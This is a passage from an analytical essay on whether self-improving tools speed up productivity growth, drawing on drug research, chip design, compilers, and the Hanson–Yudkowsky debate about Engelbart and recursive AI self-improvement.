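In agriculture and the four industries they also examine, the gap is at least 3 points. These figures are lower bounds if the tasks firms automate use, on average, at least as much labour as the tasks they leave to people. The near-zero figure for people seems less strange given that the official statistics already exclude the effect of longer schooling. Without a computer, a graduate today is probably not much better at inverting a matrix than a graduate in 1950 was.

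Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving at the same rate, but firms had automated no more tasks after 1950. They find that at least 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity would have disappeared. Machines would have become extremely good at the tasks they already did in 1950, and those tasks would have become so cheap that further improvement hardly mattered. Machines' share of income would have fallen to almost nothing, instead of reaching 42 percent. If automation had stopped in 1987, carmakers would have lost 57 percent of their later productivity growth, and the retail and software industries would have lost 50 percent each.

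On this account, automation mattered greatly without raising the growth rate. As the tasks machines did became cheap, further improvements in the machines brought smaller gains, and firms kept growth going by giving them new tasks. Conversable Economist similarly suggests that the American economy may have needed all the great innovations of the last 150 years just to keep growing at 2 percent.

The exact numbers deserve little confidence. To measure how much firms had automated, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the tasks in each industry and judge, decade by decade, whether machines did them. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the central finding nearly disappears. In a January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called this measure the key "weak link" in their results.

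The result also depends on the elasticity. The January draft assumed 0.5 and found a gap of at least 5 points, with 134 percent of growth lost, meaning that productivity would have fallen. The March version assumes 0.3. At 0.1, the loss is 57 percent. The calculation also assumes that inventors would have kept improving the old machines just as quickly, although they would probably have changed what they worked on.

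This accounting covers the production of goods and services in general. For research, Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, proposes asking what share of a field's tasks a machine performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the other tasks limit the result. These questions can be roughly answered for drug research, where the tools, the results and the main obstacle are all fairly well documented.

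### Cheaper molecules, dearer drugs

In 2012 Jack Scannell and his co-authors compared the tools of drug research with its results. During the 1980s and 1990s, the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold. DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster after the 1970s. The hours of work needed to find a protein's structure with X-rays, as Kendrew did for myoglobin, fell at least a thousandfold. From the mid-1990s, the cost of testing a collection of compounds against a protein fell tenfold.

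Over the same decades, drugs became far more expensive to discover. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, report that the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per new drug doubled about every nine years between 1950 and 2010, a roughly hundredfold increase. The 2012 paper named the trend Eroom's Law, spelling "Moore" backwards, in reference to Moore's Law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip. Bloom and colleagues estimate a slower decline, a halving every twenty years, partly because their estimate starts in 1970 and divides spending by wages.

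Weak links alone would not produce such a decline. If testing molecules became free and nothing else changed, the number of drugs per dollar would rise to a ceiling. Since the number fell a hundredfold instead, some other part of the work must have become much harder, or companies must have become much worse at it.

The 2012 paper suggested several causes: a new drug had to be better than all the old ones, regulators had become more cautious, companies habitually added staff and money, and they put too much faith in testing huge numbers of molecules. Scannell and Bosley modelled the last of these problems mathematically.

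Before giving a compound to people, a company tests it on a stand-in for the disease, such as an infected mouse, a dish of tumour cells or a computer simulation. Scannell and Bosley define a stand-in's "predictive validity" as the correlation between compounds' results in the stand-in and their results in patients. They find that when good drugs are rare, a change of 0.1 in this correlation can offset a tenfold or even hundredfold change in the number of compounds a company can test.

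In a simplified case, a company tests 1,000 compounds and picks the one with the best score. If the correlation between test scores and performance in patients is 0.5, that compound will on average perform 1.6 standard deviations better in patients than a typical one. With 10,000 compounds, the figure rises to 1.9. But if the correlation also falls to 0.4, the figure is only 1.5, slightly worse than with 1,000 compounds and the original correlation.

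Poor tests can also go unnoticed for years. A cheap laboratory test may agree well with the next laboratory test but poorly with results in patients, so a project that relies on it will seem to be going well until clinical trials. The 2026 review *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* reports that only about 10 percent of drugs that enter trials win approval, and estimates that failures account for about three quarters of the cost of developing drugs. Making the early chemistry cheaper saves little of that money if the compounds keep failing, and Scannell and Bosley report that they fail more often than in the 1970s.

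Stand-ins may have got worse on average because the good ones led to effective drugs and were then no longer needed. Animals with bacterial infections were a reliable guide to what would work in people, and companies had launched nearly all antibiotics by 1970. When the patents ran out, these drugs became cheap but worked as well as before, which left little profit in replacing them. Scannell notes in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that generic drugs made up about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and make up over 90 percent today. Companies have therefore moved on to diseases such as Alzheimer's and advanced cancers, for which the stand-ins are poor. They have also given up some productive methods for good reason, since doctors in the 1950s and 1960s experimented on patients in ways that would horrify people now.

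This is the kind of difficulty the imaginary battery company faced, where the remaining problems got harder faster than the tools improved. Scannell thinks there are still plenty of possible molecules and targets, but researchers lack a cheap way to tell which of them will work. Scannell and Bosley offer the decline in predictive validity as a hypothesis, which is hard to test because companies rarely measure most of these correlations directly.

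Companies also have little reason to develop better animal and cell tests. They can patent a molecule, but once a better test has led to a successful early trial, competitors can pursue the same approach without having paid for the test. In 2018 about 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials, although according to Scannell nearly everyone involved considered the animal and cell tests behind them inadequate.

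American regulators approved 20 to 30 new drugs a year for decades, and since 2010 the number has roughly doubled. Drugs per dollar have also risen, but only modestly compared with the earlier fall. Each new drug can treat fewer patients on average, because more of them are for rare diseases.

The recovery fits Scannell's explanation well. Cheap sequencing helped where it improved the weak link, because genetic methods let researchers identify patients who share a single faulty gene and build good stand-ins for their disease. It has helped much less with common diseases, in which single genes matter less. *From Virtual Molecules to Clinical Trials*, published in 2026, finds that cheaper computing and sequencing have not removed the biological and clinical causes of failure.

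### Were the gains only late?

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow, who had devised the standard way of measuring total factor productivity, remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists came to call this the productivity paradox. In 1990 the economic historian Paul David suggested that the gains were real but late, as they had been with the electric motor.

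The first public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American factories saw their big productivity gains from electricity only in the 1920s. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long shaft, and belts carried the power from the shaft to each machine. Many owners at first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shaft, which gained them little. They gained much more after giving each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines to suit the work, though this often required a new building. survival8 (2026), a blog that reproduces a talk by Charles Jones, compares electricity with computers and notes that computers needed spreadsheets, databases and reorganised businesses before they raised productivity.

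For some years David seemed to be right. Output per hour in American business had grown by about 1.5 percent a year since the early 1970s, but from the mid-1990s it grew by nearly 3 percent a year. Part of the faster growth came from computer makers, whose products were improving very fast, and much of the rest came from heavy users of computers, such as retailers and wholesalers. Around 2004, growth fell back to about its earlier rate.

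We would expect a one-time gain to produce a temporary revival, since growth rises while businesses reorganise and slows once they have finished. The economist Syverson (2026) writes that past general-purpose technologies, including the computer, sped up productivity growth, while Jones observes that none of them changed the long-run growth rate. These claims can both be true if each speed-up was temporary.

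The theory of late gains fits businesses better than research. On American campuses, papers and citations rose within years of a computer's arrival. Desktop computers have been common in laboratories since the 1980s, about as long as factories took to benefit from electricity. This evidence is not decisive, because David's comparison sets no limit on how long the delay can last, and researchers in some fields may still be learning how to use their computers.

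The delay and weak-link explanations also overlap. Redesigning a factory or laboratory can itself be a weak link, because it takes judgement, negotiation and training, which faster computers do little to speed up. The explanations differ most clearly in what would happen if computers stopped improving tomorrow. If the gains are merely late, productivity should keep rising for years as people learn to use the machines they already have. But if weak links are the main constraint, most of the benefit of today's computers has already arrived, and more will come only when people improve or automate the other tasks.

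The share of income going to computers rose during the revival, when businesses were apparently finding new uses for computers faster than prices fell, and it has fallen since. This is weak evidence that new uses have not kept up with falling prices, although the boom in internet companies probably inflated the peak.

Economists are now having the same argument about AI. Erik Brynjolfsson holds that a new technology first makes productivity look worse, because firms spend heavily on training and reorganisation that the statistics mostly don't count as output. In his account, productivity looks better later, once that spending starts to raise output. Fortune (2026) reports his estimate that American productivity grew by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade, and his view that these later gains are beginning. The estimate draws on a revision that cut the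 number of jobs added that year from 584,000 to 181,000. But one year of strong output and weak hiring could have other causes, and even the revival of the 1990s faded after almost a decade.

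## What happened when computers were used to design better computers?

Engineers who design computers can use each new machine to design the next, whereas a biologist with a faster computer does little to help the people who make computers. Chip designers have therefore probably come closer than any other large profession to what Engelbart meant by bootstrapping.

IBM was using computers to document its own computers by the late 1950s, according to the Computer History Museum's *Computer Aided Design Tools Developed for ICs*. By 1966 its engineers could enter a circuit on a graphical display, and software would check it for errors and convert it into the patterns the factory needed.

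### The 486 on a 386

Processor designers first describe what the processor should do at each tick of its clock. They turn that description into logic gates, small groups of transistors that each carry out one logical operation, and then turn the gates into a layout, which shows where every transistor and wire will go. At each stage they have to check that the new version does the same thing as the last. Software can simulate the design, produce the gates and layout, and do much of the checking. The finished chip then goes into new computers, which run this software faster for the next design.

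In the 1970s Intel's engineers still did most of this with pencil and paper. Lattin, who worked at Intel, reported in *VLSI Design Methodology* (1979) that a layout designer completed only five to ten transistors a day, including checks and corrections, and that the rate was falling as chips became more complicated. Lattin expected chips with 100,000 transistors by 1982. With existing methods, laying out one of these chips would take 60 person-years and debugging it would take another 60, so factories would soon be able to make chips that were too complicated to design in time.

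Lattin's remedy was to design processors with more repetition, which did not depend on faster computers. Memory chips are easy to lay out because they repeat one small cell thousands of times. He measured repetition by dividing the number of transistors on a chip by the number that somebody had to draw. The ratio was 1.06 for Intel's 8080 and 4.4 for its 8086. He thought 10 to 20 was possible, which would cut the 60 years of layout to about five. Intel's 80286, with 134,000 transistors, came out in 1982.

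Software took over more of the design work on the next few processors. Gelsinger, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2016) describe in *Coping with the Complexity of Microprocessor Design at Intel* how Intel borrowed programs from researchers at Berkeley. One of these programs arranged the 386's gates by trial and error, and the engineers had plenty of time on a large IBM computer to keep adjusting it to find better layouts. The 486 had over four times as many transistors, and Intel doubted that it could find, train or manage a team much larger than the hundred or so people who eventually designed the chip. Its engineers therefore built a system that automatically turned a circuit's description into a layout. They used it for the chip's control circuits and laid out the more regular parts by hand.

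Late in the 486 project, Intel moved its designers to workstations. They were keen to design the 486 on 386 machines, the Pentium on 486 machines, and so on. Intel also linked its workstations around the world, so that engineers in one time zone could run simulations on machines whose users had gone home.

Faster computers did not necessarily speed up the design of the next processor. Suppose that each processor has four times as many transistors as the last and runs four times as fast. Simulating one tick of the next processor's clock then takes about four times as many calculations, so it takes about as long on the new machines as the previous simulation did on the old ones. A more complicated chip can also go wrong in more ways, so engineers have to simulate more ticks to find the mistakes. Gelsinger and colleagues write that the work of checking grew faster than the processors did, and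 that simulation for this purpose takes more than 80 percent of the computing. The first Pentium still went on sale with a flaw that made some calculations slightly wrong.

Whenever a task became too laborious, Intel found or wrote a tool for it, and then another task held up the work. By the time of the Pentium, software could handle the control circuits, but laying out the circuits that process data was too slow. The layout designers had a new editor but still drew one shape at a time, as they had before. Some basic training and a few extra tools tripled their productivity within weeks. This fits Engelbart's prediction that new equipment would be of little use without training and new methods. Other engineers resisted Intel's standard library of gates because each project team wanted some gates of its own.

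Gelsinger and colleagues described their own successes, partly from memory, and gave few measurements. But others in the industry were trying to measure how quickly designers were improving.

### The design productivity gap

In 1997 SEMATECH, a consortium of chip makers, warned that chip design was falling behind manufacturing. Foster (2013) recalls in *Why the design productivity gap never happened* that manufacturing capability was growing by about 40 percent a year and design capability by about 20 percent. At those rates, the team needed to design the largest possible chip doubles every four and a half years. A lecture on nanoHUB (2023) reproduces SEMATECH figures that show a wider gap, with annual growth of 58 percent in manufacturing and 21 percent in design. At these rates, if a chip took 210 people three years to design in 1997, its successor in 2002 would take 800 people.

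The industry also published a regular forecast, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). ITRS's *Design* (2001) called the cost of design the greatest threat to further progress. It also contained estimates of how much designers had improved:

| Year | New tool or method | Gates per designer per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Starting point | 4,000 |
| 1993 | Software that places and wires gates | 5,550 |
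| 1995 | Engineers who each cover several stages of design | 9,090 |
| 1997 | Reuse of small blocks from earlier designs | 40,000 |
| 1999 | Reuse of large blocks | 56,000 |
| 2001 | Integrated tools from description to layout | 91,000 |

This is a 23-fold improvement in eleven years, or 33 percent a year. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, it grows by about 41 percent a year, so a design team would have to double in size only every eleven years to keep up. This may be partly why, according to Foster, the industry never felt the effects of the gap.

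Reusing old designs produced the largest gains, a factor of about 6 in the table, compared with less than 4 for everything else combined. A designer who copies a block of 50,000 gates is credited with all of them, so these figures include copied work as well as new work. The level of productivity is also very uncertain. A Japanese working group's estimate for 1999 was 6 to 12 times higher.

ITRS estimated that a chip for a handheld organiser cost $15 million to design in 2001 and would have cost $342 million without the improvements made since 1993. For a later portable device, ITRS's *Design* (2011) put the design cost at $25.7 million with the improvements and about $7.7 billion without them.

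These savings are less certain than they look. The 2001 comparison mostly repeats the 23-fold gain in the table. *DAC 2011* (2011), by the market research firm Semico, reports complaints that the roadmap's well-known cost chart used figures from only one company and a single design. The roadmap's design group also thought the industry spent too little on design tools, so it had a reason to emphasise their value. And companies would have made simpler chips rather than pay $7.7 billion to design a chip for a portable device.

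That is still a strong reason to think the tools mattered. At Lattin's optimistic rate of ten transistors a day, a chip with a billion transistors would take 400,000 person-years to lay out. Even if the layout repeated itself as much as he hoped, it would take at least 20,000. Without design software, companies could hardly have made such chips.

Designers are still under pressure despite these tools. Semiconductor Engineering's *Chasing The Next Level Of Productivity* cites forecasts in which the cost of developing a chip almost triples between two recent generations of manufacturing, and warns that there are too few engineers to meet demand unless each gets more done. Work has also shifted toward checking designs, and by 2001 microprocessor teams had twice as many people checking designs as producing them. Software already made up about 80 percent of the cost of developing products with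 built-in chips, and better tools for laying out transistors do not reduce that share of the work.

### What programming tools can remove

Programmers can also write programs that help them write other programs. A compiler, for example, translates a readable programming language into the machine's instructions. Such languages are called high-level because they leave out details of the machine, such as where it stores each number. Brooks (1986) reports in *No Silver Bullet* that most observers credited high-level languages with making programmers at least five times as productive.

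Interactive computing also helped, though not as much. Programmers who had to wait for a shared machine to run their work forgot the details of what they had been doing. Time-sharing, which let many people use one computer at once, spared them much of this. But people don't notice a delay shorter than about a tenth of a second, so there is no benefit in making a computer respond faster than that.

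Frederick Brooks, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, concluded that these tools had removed only what he called accidental difficulties, which come from the way people currently produce software. The essential difficulty is working out what the program should do and how its many parts should fit together. Customers often can't say exactly what they want until they have tried a version of the program, and a better programming language doesn't solve that problem.

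Removing all the accidental difficulties could bring a tenfold gain only if they took up at least nine-tenths of a programmer's time, and Brooks doubted that they still did. The reasoning is the same as in Amdahl's law. He predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade, although he thought steady work on many smaller improvements could. He believed that thinking was already the main activity in a programmer's day, and he expected it to remain so even with a workstation ten times faster.

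Brooks answered complaints about slow progress in software by saying that hardware was the exception, having improved a million-fold in price and performance in thirty years. Software also has less of the repetition that saved Lattin's designers so much drawing. When two parts of a program are alike, a programmer turns them into one part and uses it twice, so nearly all the remaining parts differ from one another.

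The closest equivalent is to buy somebody else's program. If a thousand customers use the same program, the programmers who wrote it are in effect a thousand times as productive. Brooks noticed that cheap hardware had indirectly encouraged this. In 1960, a company that had paid $2 million for a computer might spend another $250,000 on a payroll program written to its own requirements. By the 1980s, a company with a $50,000 machine could not afford that, so it bought a standard program and changed how it ran its payroll.

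Brooks's arithmetic is sound, but he did not measure how much of a programmer's work was essential. That is also hard to judge in advance, because a task can seem essential until someone automates it. Intel's early engineers took pride in clever arrangements of individual transistors, but software later produced good circuits from standard gates without such arrangements.

Brooks did not expect artificial intelligence to change his conclusion. He was thinking of speech and image recognition, and of expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists. He thought speech and image recognition would make little difference, because the hard part of writing software was deciding what to say. He had higher hopes for expert systems, which could pass on the best programmers' experience to inexperienced ones, but he thought useful systems would be difficult to build in many ways. His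 argument applies to any tool that only helps people express a design, but a machine that could work out the design itself would also reduce the essential difficulty.

### A compiler that compiles itself

A compiler translates programs into machine instructions, and because it is itself a program, it can translate itself. Olsen's *The First Lisp Compiler* describes an early case, a compiler for the language Lisp that Timothy Hart and Michael Levin wrote in Lisp around 1961. At first they could run it only on an interpreter, which carries out a program step by step without translating it into machine instructions. They used the interpreted compiler to translate its own text. Compiled programs ran about 40 times as fast as interpreted ones, so the compiler had made itself much faster.

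A compiler could speed itself up this way only once. The faster compiler still follows the same rules, so if it translates its own text again, it produces the same program in less time.

The engineers who build GCC, a widely used compiler, test it by having it compile itself. They build GCC with whatever compiler they have, use the result to build GCC again, and use that second version to build a third. According to *Makefile Targets*, a page of GCC's manual, the second and third versions should match, because a compiler's output should not depend on which compiler built it.

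The online essay *Sustained Strong Recursion* compares the self-improving compiler to buying a single bond. If someone puts $100,000 into bonds at 5 percent and spends the interest, they get $5,000 every year, but if they reinvest 80 percent of the interest, the whole sum grows by 4 percent a year.

Even if programmers use the time a faster compiler saves them to think of better rules for translating programs, the savings shrink quickly. A programmer who spends two hours of an eight-hour day waiting for a compiler will wait only three minutes if it becomes 40 times faster, which leaves about a third more time for other work. Making it another 40 times faster saves less than three more minutes a day.

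### Eighteen times the researchers

Chip makers reinvested heavily. Bloom and colleagues collected data on research spending by 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of manufacturing equipment from around the world. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip grew steadily by about 35 percent a year while research effort rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18.

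If research productivity had stayed constant, 18 times as many researchers would have improved chips 18 times as fast, and the number of transistors on a chip would have doubled about every 40 days by 2014. As many researchers as were employed in 1971, working on the chips of 2014 with the tools of 2014, would have increased that number by only about 2 percent a year.

The size of the fall depends on which research is included. Companies such as IBM and Samsung make many products besides processors, and even a chip company's later research may have little to do with the number of transistors on a chip. Bloom and colleagues tried several ways of dealing with this, using patents to estimate how much of a company's research concerned semiconductors.

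| Research counted | Fall in research productivity, 1971–2014 | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 10 |
| Each company's semiconductor share only | 8-fold | 15 |
| The same, with less weight on conglomerates and some newer companies | 11-fold | 12 |
| All research by chip companies, with less weight on conglomerates | 26-fold | 9 |
| Intel only, semiconductor share | 347-fold | 5 |
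| Intel and AMD only, semiconductor share | 352-fold | 5 |

Intel's figures alone are a poor measure of how much harder the problem became. Intel was a young company in 1971, with 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending, and much of its later growth came from taking on a larger share of work that other companies had been doing. A range of 8 to 26 is more believable. Incomplete records of research in the early years could still exaggerate the fall, though Bloom and colleagues took care to include companies that have since disappeared.

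These figures include the help that chip researchers got from faster computers, better design software and advances in other fields. The count of research effort covers only companies, so it leaves out Berkeley's research even though that work contributed to the results. If these tools made the average researcher ten times as effective, the difficulty of improving chips rose 180-fold.

The 23-fold gain in the roadmap can't replace that guess of ten, because designers are only some of the researchers. Fitting more transistors on a chip mainly requires making them smaller, which takes better optics, materials and factory equipment. Computers help with these too, but a faster processor isn't enough to produce a better lens. According to ITRS, the industry invested far more in manufacturing technology than in design technology. Design software, where better computers most directly helped people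 design the next ones, was therefore a fairly small part of the whole effort.

Using computers to design better computers still achieved a great deal. Transistor counts rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, and each doubling took only about 14 percent more researchers than the one before. Design software let engineers use those transistors, and the computers they built ran the next generation of software. This helped sustain exponential growth for over forty years, but the growth did not accelerate, even with 18 times as many researchers.

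Companies partly chose that steady pace. Bloom and colleagues note that many research programmes treated the doubling of transistor density as a target, and a company with such a target may hire only as many researchers as it needs to meet it. With more researchers, the industry might have moved faster for a time. If better computers had helped chip design more than its growing difficulty hindered it, companies could have met the same target with fewer researchers each year, but they needed more.

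## Why did Engelbart's team not pull ahead of everyone else?

The chip industry had thousands of researchers using computers to design better computers. Engelbart tried to set up a similar loop in a single laboratory. In 1968 the laboratory was years ahead of its time, but its lead never grew. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about why on a blog in November 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints the exchange. They mainly disagreed about whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world, and Hanson brought up Engelbart as the closest available test case.

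### UberTool

Tools often help people improve other tools, sometimes in a loop, as when better computers help people write better chip-design software, which helps them design better computers. Hanson thought such loops contribute to ordinary economic growth. When a loop is short and each tool greatly helps improve the next, the whole set can improve unusually fast, but these bursts usually end quickly. He counted at most three in human history large and lasting enough to substantially change the growth rate of the world economy.

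He then imagined a company called UberTool, which has found a promising set of such tools and plans to spend millions on improving them. It may sell a few minor patents, but it keeps its main improvements secret and uses them to make its own toolmakers more productive. It continues until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. The potential profit is so large that an investor might accept a very small chance of success. Hanson asked what could persuade an investor that the company had even that chance.

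The next day Hanson named Engelbart as the person he knew who had come closest to a plan like UberTool's. Engelbart had understood early that computer tools were especially good at improving one another. He also had a detailed and largely correct idea of what they would look like, and he led a skilled team that built them. Hanson granted that Engelbart had never suggested his team might take over the world, but if such a plan could work, these were favourable conditions for it. Yet the team lost most of its funding and scattered, and its tools did not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving its tools.

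### Thousands of small insights

Hanson thought that most tools need thousands of small insights, as well as key ideas, before they are really effective. For instance, somebody has to discover what a program should do when two people change the same line at once. These insights usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools. Hanson did not think that Engelbart had missed a few key ideas, and he doubted that seeing a demonstration of future software would have made much difference.

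Suppose a good system needs 5,000 such insights, and each person working on it finds ten a year. A team of 20 would need 25 years, while a thousand people who shared everything and never duplicated one another's work would need six months. Even if the team's tools doubled its speed, it would need 12.5 years, and by then the larger community would have moved on to something else.

Hanson added in a comment that insights probably vary enormously in scope. A few help with many kinds of problems and give a lasting advantage, while a great many help with only a narrow set and lose their value once those problems no longer matter. Engelbart had several broad insights. His team also got many of its tools to work, so Hanson's argument depends on the difference between a tool that works in a demonstration and one that saves its users a lot of time.

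A story in Engelbart's *Improving Our Ability to Improve* (2003) supports Hanson. He recalls that companies were charging as much as $50 a user for programs that read linked electronic documents when the web browser Mosaic appeared. Mosaic could do much less, but it was free and gave access to information on the Web from all over the world, and it soon changed the whole business. In this case the size of the community mattered more than the quality of the tool, though the price must have helped.

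### The work that tools did not reach

Yudkowsky argued that Engelbart's team did not pull ahead because most thinking happens in mental processes that people cannot observe in themselves and that no screen or keyboard can reach. People can notice the word "apple" and write it down, but they cannot observe how their brains picture an apple upside down. He thought Engelbart had mistaken the visible part of thinking for most of it, much as AI researchers did at the time.

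Engelbart used writing as an example. Suppose he expects cutting and pasting text to make writers 20 percent more productive. That would be right if a writer spent about 17 of every 100 hours on typewriter work that cutting and pasting eliminates, since the same writing would then take 83 hours. If he has overestimated this time by a factor of ten, the writer saves only 1.7 hours, and productivity rises by a little under 2 percent. The writer spends the other 98 hours finding good sentences and arguments, which the computer does not speed up.

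Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really thought that modern computers had made office workers only 10 percent more productive than in 1950, even at making better computer tools. Yudkowsky replied that he was counting only improvements that help people make further improvements. He doubted that computer science would be far behind if nobody had invented the mouse, and pointed out that some programmers still swore by Emacs, an old text editor they could use without a mouse.

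The distinction is sound, but the mouse is easier to dismiss than other tools. Brooks reported that most observers credited high-level programming languages with making programmers at least five times as productive, and programmers write the next set of tools. Licklider thought that preparation took up 85 percent of his thinking time, which would leave far less hidden work than in Yudkowsky's example. Both figures are rough, but Yudkowsky's are only illustrations. His 2 percent is probably much too low for the programmers whom Engelbart wanted to help first. The argument can still hold with a larger number, however, because even a fivefold gain may happen only once.

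Yudkowsky also thought that Engelbart had imagined users who were as capable as he was. He cited the 43 people at Microsoft who discussed the Windows Vista shutdown menu for over a year and produced a couple of hundred lines of code and an unimpressive menu. Users' lesser ability may help explain why the public got less out of computers than Engelbart had hoped, but it does little to explain the results of his own hand-picked team.

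### A chain reaction that dies out

Yudkowsky borrowed a number from nuclear physics to describe how one improvement leads to another. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of further splits each split causes.

On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago slowly pulled a control rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite. While k, the average number of new fissions caused by each fission, was below 1, the radiation rose after each pull and then levelled off. After the last pull k was 1.0006, and the radiation doubled every two minutes, whereas at 0.9994 it would have levelled off again. Fermi let the pile run for 28 minutes, enough for 14 doublings, or a 16,000-fold increase.

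Applied to tools, k is the size of each round of improvement relative to the round before. If k stays constant and below 1,

**total gain = first gain ÷ (1 − k)**

Yudkowsky imagined a compiler that makes itself 20 percent faster and uses the time it saves to look for more ways to speed itself up. Suppose each gain is k times the one before. If k is 0.2, the successive gains are 20, 4 and 0.8 percentage points, and the total never passes 25 percent. If k were 0.9, the total would be ten times the first gain, and at 0.9994 it would be about 1,700 times. A small rise in k therefore increases the total far more when k is close to 1 than when it is well below 1.

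He supposed that a team like Engelbart's makes a 50 percent productivity gain, which leads to another 10 percent and then another 1 percent. Together, these gains make the team about 67 percent more productive. If the outside world has a thousand times as many people, it still does about 600 times as much work as the team.

The comparison with uranium is loose. Yudkowsky acknowledged that a programmer cannot apply the same improvement to the same line of code repeatedly, so improvements would not multiply as smoothly as neutrons. His k also depends on both how useful new tools are for making tools and how hard the next improvement is to find. When a 50 percent gain leads to only another 10 percent, either could be the reason. Progress continues even when k is below 1, because people go on making improvements by their own efforts, but each improvement adds only a limited amount to what they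 would have achieved anyway.

### One percent of the progress

A small team also gets most of its progress from other people. Engelbart's laboratory depended on manufacturers for its computers, on a utility for its electricity and on other researchers for much of its knowledge. Yudkowsky supposed that a team creates 1 percent of the progress it uses. A team that uses 100 improvements a year would then make one and get 99 from outside. If it became 50 percent more productive, it would make 1.5, which would raise the total to 100.5, a gain of half a percent.

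The same calculation shows how much a team would have to improve before its total rate of progress doubled:

| Share of its progress that the team makes itself | Effect of a 50 percent productivity gain | Productivity needed to double total progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 101 times |
| 10% | 5% | 11 times |
| 50% | 25% | 3 times |
| 100% | 50% | 2 times |

Yudkowsky remarked that companies and universities routinely waste more than 10 percent of their scientists' potential by putting obstacles in their way, so a gain of half a percent would easily go unnoticed.

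A team can raise its share by making more of what it uses. But Yudkowsky did not think Engelbart would have succeeded even with his own chip factory and power station, because using computers to make computers does not help enough to keep k above 1. He also guessed that nobody in 1950 could have taken over the world with a modern computer and its software, since computing relies on a chain of factories. Hanson made a similar point about time travel, that a small team cannot get ahead of the much larger world it depends on.

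### A tool that is itself a mind

Yudkowsky made an exception for a tool that is a mind. Such a tool could take over more and more of the thinking that outside engineers do, including the hidden part. The team would then make most of its own progress, and each improvement could help with everything that followed. He asked readers to imagine that every click of Engelbart's mouse had raised the user's IQ by one point. The user would soon be better at inventing things in general, including computer mice.

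Hanson was not persuaded that minds were so special. He replied that many important innovations had given people something new to improve deliberately, and each had made it easier to improve everything else, yet the growth rate had very rarely changed. He asked why Yudkowsky called only changes to the mind "recursive", and he saw no reason an AI would build on its own successes any better than a human team with good tools.

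Yudkowsky answered that a change to the thinking process affects everything that depends on it, from scientific method down to the design of a particular bridge. That is plausible, but in 2008 there was little evidence for it. The closest case was EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat developed around 1980. It used rules of thumb and could rewrite them, including the rules for rewriting rules. It became champion of a war game between spaceship fleets without having played a human before. But its improvements to itself soon led to fewer and fewer further improvements, and Lenat could not get the process going again.

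Yudkowsky thought that EURISKO lacked the abstract insight that lets people solve a whole class of problems at once. Lenat concluded that it had too little knowledge, and started Cyc, a project to give a computer a huge stock of everyday facts. Hanson found Lenat's theory quite plausible, and it fits his own view that success takes many small pieces. Whichever of them was right, EURISKO is good evidence that a system can stall even with access to its own workings, though we can't infer much from it about a system that reasons as well as a person.

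### What Engelbart wrote

Yudkowsky based his account of Engelbart's mistake on one report from 1962, and admitted that he was reading heavily between the lines. The report only partly supports this account. Engelbart distinguished conscious from unconscious thinking and wrote that "we don't know the processes" by which understanding develops. He suggested that it might be like growing a garden, training a basketball team or assembling a machine. He thought researchers could find out what helped by experiment, without first understanding how the mind worked.

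Other passages fit Yudkowsky's reading better. Engelbart doubted that intelligence was what limited people's effectiveness. In his fictional demonstration, a man called Joe asks a computer to define a new concept. The computer questions Joe for a little over a minute and then produces a definition that people find hard to improve. It can do this because Joe's group writes its arguments in a special language, precise enough for a computer to work with their meaning. For decades afterwards, no computer could do anything like this reliably. Engelbart had noticed the hidden part of thinking, but he probably underestimated how hard it would be for a machine to help with it.

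Engelbart ran one small experiment on how tools affect thought. He tied a pencil to a brick and found that writing with it was slow, clumsy and tiring. If people had never had anything better, he reasoned, they would have kept fewer records and worked out fewer long arguments, and their concepts would have developed differently. That seems right, but the experiment tested only handwriting, and it doesn't show that a tool better than a pencil would improve thinking as much as a very bad one might hold it back.

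### Was he trying to pull ahead?

Unlike UberTool, which keeps its improvements secret, Engelbart wanted to spread his. In 1962 he hoped that his research would guide manufacturers, and that ambitious people who saw the results would create a market for more radical equipment. By 2003 he was arguing that even competitors should work together on learning how to improve, because they would gain more that way. His examples were industry-wide quality standards and the Defense Department's early spending on what became the Internet. The Marron Institute quotes the designer Bret Victor, who describes Engelbart's vision as collaborative from the beginning. Engelbart therefore did not fail by his own standards when his laboratory did not pull ahead of the industry.

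But Engelbart did expect the gains to build on one another. In *Bootstrapping Our Collective IQ and Aerospace Industry*, a 1999 talk, he recalls that using new abilities to improve the process of improvement had "looked like a sure winner". So it is fair to ask why his own team did not get noticeably faster.

In 2003 Engelbart blamed markets for the slow progress of computing as a whole. He argued that companies that listen to existing customers keep making better tricycles and never invent the bicycle, which is harder to ride but much faster. He was disappointed that a major search site had left out some of its more powerful tools because test users found them difficult. Market pressure may explain why the public got a simpler system than his, but it cannot explain what happened in his laboratory, where the staff had the full system and good reason to master it.

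Engelbart's team may have had too little time, since its funding began to shrink when the full system had barely started working. Nobody measured the team's speed, so the tools may also have helped considerably, but not enough to stand out against the progress of the whole industry.

### Did the whole industry become UberTool?

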